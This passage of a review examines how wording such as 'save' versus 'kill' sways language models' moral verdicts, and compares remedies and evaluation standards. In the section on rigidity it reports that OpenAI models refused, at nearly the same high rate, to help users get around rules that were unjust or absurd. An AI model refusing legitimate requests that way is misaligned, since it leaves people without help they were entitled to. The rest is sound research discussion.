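A better use of raters' time is to show them both wordings and let them reconsider. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who reconsidered this way resolved nearly half of their inconsistencies. Developers could then train the model on the revised judgments.

The model could also answer both versions and tell the user if the answers differ. Running the same prompt several times is a weaker check, because it would catch only some of the fragile verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed more often on dilemmas where the model was already inconsistent, but the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model.

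### If the model relies on a lexical shortcut

If a model relies on lexical shortcuts, its moral judgments seem sensible until a case is unusual. It might condemn a firefighter who "kills the power" to a burning house, or approve of a cruel act because the description is full of words like "care" and "protect". Safeguards that depend on particular words can also miss harmful requests written in neutral language.

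A model can have this fault and still agree with human judgments almost all the time. In the invented set of 1,000 descriptions used earlier, 200 contained "kill", and only ten of those described acts that were not wrong. A model that condemned every act described with "kill" and judged all the others correctly would agree with people 99% of the time. If half of the 200 described acts that were not wrong, agreement would fall to 90% overall and to 50% on the "kill" sentences. Schröder and colleagues found a similar drop when their small edits cut the correlation between models and people from at least .97 to at most .64, although a shortcut was only one possible cause.

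Whether more ratings help depends on what people rate. If 1% of ordinary descriptions are exceptions to the shortcut, 10,000 new ratings will include only about 100 of them, and the other 9,900 will do little to discourage the shortcut. Writing 100 exceptions on purpose takes much less work. The raters also need to read these descriptions closely, since people may themselves have missed some of the edits in Schröder and colleagues' experiment.

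The fitting remedy is to train on pairs of cases that keep the suspicious word but change the facts. Research on refusals suggests this could help but has limits. In an experiment by Xue and colleagues, training on harmless requests with suspicious wording almost ended refusals of maths problems, but the model still refused many other harmless requests.

### If the model makes a reasonable inference

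A model may be right to change its verdict when a user writes that a vet "killed" the dog instead of "put down" the dog, because the choice of word is evidence about what happened. The change is a problem when the model infers the wrong thing from the word. For example, someone writing in a second language may say "killed" because it is the only word they know, and the model may then blame a vet who did nothing unusual.

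A model's agreement with people doesn't show that its inference is sound, because both may be wrong for the same reason. Training on more human ratings would reinforce the inference, which is useful if raters know as much about the speaker as the model will in deployment, but harmful if they are guessing.

Often the best remedy is for the model to ask how the dog died, or to state its assumption so that the user can correct it. Training the model to give the same verdict whatever the wording would also prevent the mistake, but it would stop the model from drawing sound inferences from the wording. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be more consistent, but acknowledges a similar tension between inferring things about users, which gives models much of their power, and ensuring that some answers do not depend on a user's race or gender.

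### What should developers aim for?

These remedies depend on some view of what makes a verdict good. Developers could try to match people's actual judgments, match the judgments people would make on reflection, or make the model give the same verdict on equivalent descriptions of a case.

#### People's judgments as they are

The best argument for training models to match people's moral judgments is that it gives developers the least power to impose their own morality. There is no agreed list of moral truths to train on, but anyone can survey people's judgments, and developers must justify a model that departs from the results. Matching people is clearly the right target for a model that simulates research participants.

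For an adviser, the obvious objection is that people give conflicting answers to questions worded with "save" and with "kill". Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar add in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that combining many people's judgments can produce contradictions even when each person is consistent. For example, suppose Ann did not turn up to help a friend move house, and three raters agree that this was wrong only if she had promised to come and was able to.

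| | Did she promise? | Was she able to come? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority answers to the separate questions are that Ann promised, that she was able to come and that she did nothing wrong. A model trained to match the majority on each question would learn this contradiction, and changing the wording or adding raters would not necessarily remove it.

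#### People's considered judgments

Developers could aim instead for the judgments that people reach after comparing cases and hearing objections. The philosopher John Rawls called the end of this process *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which someone has adjusted their principles and verdicts until the two fit together. This keeps human judgment as the standard but leaves out mistakes that people would reject on reflection. Someone who approves of "saving five" but condemns "killing one" may well want to change one of those answers after seeing that both phrases describe the same act.

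Deciding when a judgment counts as considered is difficult. Many inconsistencies persist after reconsideration, and even moral philosophers show framing effects. Two people may also reflect carefully and end up disagreeing.

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an attempt to build this process into software. Several model-based agents work from a first intuition about a moral question, compare it with principles, and revise the judgment. The version that used several models and a library of ethical principles scored highest for consistency and justifiability. The system produced these scores itself, so they are weak evidence that its advice resembles what people would conclude on reflection.

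#### Consistency across equivalent descriptions

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right verdict. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that reverses its verdict when only the presentation changes to one that answers 4 to 3 + 1 and 5 to 1 + 3. The two answers are enough to show that something went wrong. Consistency also matters for fairness, since people in the same situation should not get different verdicts because of their demographic group. Madur gave models ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in someone's group. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts on three of the ten without reasoning and on one with it, though ten scenarios are too few to show that reasoning helped.

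The main objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports an example from Google DeepMind, where researchers had a small Gemma model write competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The table shows how the model did on separate tests.

| Test | Before | After |
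|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's slanted account of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was less sensitive to order, but its judgment was the same or slightly worse. Training also made it write more decisively, with more "must" and "should". With four chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model showed a more extreme result. Its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's slanted account in 29.0% of cases. A developer who measured only the effect of order would have picked this version, even though it was the easiest to mislead.

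Stable judgments can also be a sign of rigidity. In the conversations that Tennant and colleagues simulated, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that the user's opinion did not significantly sway, but it also responded least to relevant new facts. In dilemmas about AI agents, new reasons in favour of an act moved its average score by 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. This small shift may reflect sensible caution about risky acts. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, 2026) gives a clearer case of rigidity. When users wanted help getting around a rule, OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether they had good grounds to refuse or the rule was unjust or absurd.

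#### Reasonable verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues prefer a standard that combines parts of all three aims. It requires a model to reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat morally similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. Two models could therefore reach different verdicts on the lever and both be reasonable.

Checking that each answer falls within the defensible range would not catch a framing effect, because yes to "save" and no to "kill" are each defensible. To catch one, developers also have to require the model to treat similar cases alike, and someone still has to decide which cases are similar. When the model acts as an adviser, human judgment seems most useful for making that decision. People who have seen both descriptions can say whether the difference between them matters, and developers can then require the model to respond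 to the differences that matter and ignore the rest.

### Remedies and what they fix

Researchers have tried changing the prompt, having the model revise its answer, and altering its hidden state. These are some of the results:

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State both probabilities | Advice changed with gain or loss wording | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| Tell the model to work out both probabilities | The same | 34.2% | 22.8% |
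| DeFrame, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap in bias score, questions about disability | 12.3 | 0.2 |
| DeFrame, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap in rate of harmful replies | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| VALIGN, Llama 3.1 8B | Decisions changed by framing | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| VALIGN, Qwen2.5 7B | The same | 32.3% | 21.1% |
| VALIGN, Mistral 7B | The same | 21.9% | 18.2% |

#### Restating the probabilities

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested three models on 32 of their scenarios, reworded as ordinary conversation. Stating the chances of both success and failure brought the changes down to the noise floor of 7.1%. Telling the model to identify both probabilities and decide from them helped much less, so it is better to restate the information than to ask the model to allow for the wording.

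The method changes only the prompt, so the effect can return if a later prompt gives only one of the probabilities. Its success also doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. When both versions mention success and failure, neither outcome stands out, both versions contain the same suspicious words, and the wording no longer shows which outcome the speaker chose to mention. In people, stating both outcomes of the sure programme in the disease problem shrank the framing effect but did not remove it.

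Zhang and colleagues caution that consistent advice can still be bad, and most of their scenarios have no known right answer. The method also requires input that can be put into a standard form. A program could restate the lever dilemma by listing who lives and who dies under each choice, but it could not standardize "killed" and "put down" without deciding what the writer meant.

#### Answering from the opposite frame

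*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model answer a question, rewrite the question in the opposite frame, write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This takes four calls to the model per question.

In tests of social bias on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the average gap between positively and negatively worded questions by 92% and the average bias score by 93%. The tests used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. The test questions left out the information needed to answer, so "unknown" was always correct. A model that had only learned to say "unknown" would get a perfect score, so this result alone cannot show that DeFrame helps a model use evidence when there is some.

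The gains were smaller elsewhere, for example in the gap in harmful replies. The opposite frame also contributed less than the headline figure suggests. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its answer without seeing the opposite frame, the gap on disability questions fell from 12.3 to 2.1. On gender questions, however, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.1, and the full method reduced it only to 2.5.

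Some of the paired statements are not equivalent either. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but someone could believe one and reject the other. They also say the method does not fully identify where the bias comes from.

#### Changing the hidden state

VALIGN, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, goes further into the model. It has three parts:

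1. A prompt tells the model to step back from how the situation is presented and judge by its core values.
2. The researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions, and turn its hidden state at that point into a direction *w*. They add a multiple of *w* to the hidden state whenever the model makes a decision.
3. They find the four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which the hidden state changes most when a description becomes more vivid or stresses short-term or long-term consequences. They then remove the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions.

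In symbols, the new hidden state is:

h′ = h + αw − Σ ((h + αw) · vᵢ) vᵢ

The last step is meant to prevent the model from using whatever distinguishes a vivid or urgent description from a plain one. The rate of changed decisions fell in all three models, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

The method seems to fix mainly the wordings it targets. When Hwang and colleagues left out the third step for Llama, short-term and long-term wording changed 45.6% of decisions, compared with 13.3% under the full method and 30.2% with no remedy. Leaving out the step made almost no difference for descriptions told from the standpoint of a particular value, which the four directions do not cover. A new kind of framing might therefore need new directions.

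A lower rate of changed decisions could also mean that the model now responds less to any change in the input. With the full method, framing changed fewer of Llama's decisions than plain paraphrases had changed before. Testing pairs of cases with different facts would show whether the model still responds to differences that matter.

Simpler remedies did badly in the same experiment. When a prompt asked for an objective evaluation, framing changed 51% to 53% of decisions. Choosing randomly between two options would produce about the same rate, so the instruction may have disrupted the decisions in some other way rather than made the models more sensitive to framing.

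#### Training on paired examples

Training could in principle change the model's habits instead of correcting each answer. *Position* proposes rewarding a model for giving matching answers to paraphrases. A simple version would lower this loss over many same-facts pairs:

loss = average of (P(yes | first wording) − P(yes | second wording))²

If a model outputs "yes" for the "save" wording 80% of the time and for the "kill" wording 35% of the time, the loss for that pair is about 0.20. The loss is zero whenever the two rates are equal, whether at 80%, 35% or 0%, so it does not depend on which verdict is better.

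Training on pairs of prompts that differ in their facts, with each prompt labeled with the right verdict, would stop the model from giving every prompt the same answer. The model would have to give the same answer to "kill one person" and "end one person's life", and a different one to "kill the engine". People would have to supply those verdicts, which again raises the question of whose judgments to use.

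Training a model to be consistent might affect only the words used in training. Researchers can check by leaving some words out. If training on "kill" also makes the model consistent on "murder" and "execute" in stories it has not seen, the model has probably learned something more general than one word. If only "kill" improves, the shortcut remains for the other words.

### What evaluators now ask for

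Matching human verdicts is still the most common test. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers, published from 2020 to 2025, that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Some papers count in more than one row:

| What the papers did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference, such as human ratings | 52 | 75% |
| Considered how the wording or presentation affects answers | 45 | 65% |
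| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Measured consistency | 28 | 41% |
| Checked whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

The most common test method is also the easiest to pass for a model that has inherited a framing effect or relies on a lexical shortcut. Very few papers tested whether a model requests more information when it needs it, which it must be able to do to avoid drawing the wrong inference from a word. The review's searches ended in July 2025, so it leaves out most of the recent work on wording.

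*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, and calls for evidence of competence. A model with a shortcut for "kill" could perform well on ordinary cases without being competent.

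Co-author Joshua May explained the proposed tests to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Evaluators should write new questions, since the standard ones and the commentary on them are already in models' training data. They should also ask each question in several wordings and formats, and vary both details that matter and details that don't. For example, a competent model should treat lying to a spouse as usually wrong but possibly fine when planning a surprise party, and its answer should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Because norms differ between cultures, the team also suggests an international effort to write culturally specific tests.

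Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant detail. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had judges compare moral analyses by models and people on twelve cases. According to Lazar, who worked on the study, the judges rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's, but the models did worse when irrelevant detail surrounded the moral facts. In a later test with 1,000 cases, capable models picked out much the same moral facts with and without the distractions. Lazar acknowledges that the test may have been too easy, although the distractions badly confused one very small model. Because the test varied irrelevant detail and not loaded wording, it is little evidence of how models respond to words like "save" and "kill".

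Lazar thinks the harder problem is *coherence*, meaning that verdicts on different cases make sense together. He and his colleagues wrote sets of seven statements in which one feature made each statement better than the last. They had models choose between these and other statements, and checked whether the models chose the better ones more often. One model that had only been pretrained scored 10%, and the best chat models scored between 70% and 80%. A similar test could help expose a shortcut, because a model that reacted only to the word "save" would rate saving five people and saving 500 as equally good.

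A low score can also result from the design of the test. RIET Lab used a benchmark to test twelve leading models on applying moral principles, and follow-up experiments suggested that much of their poor performance came from the answer format and how the task was presented. Good results may likewise hold only for the wordings tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports an experiment on whether models attend first to a living being or to an object. Rewording 262 of its prompts caused no reliable change in four models, but the paper warns that other rewordings might still have an effect.

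Snoswell and colleagues also want to know whether a model's stated reasons are the real basis for its verdicts, which none of the 69 papers investigated. One way to test this is to reword dilemmas. If a model approves of pulling the lever because five lives outweigh one, that reason applies equally when the prompt uses the word "kill". If the model then rejects the act because killing is always wrong, its two stated reasons cannot both explain its verdicts.
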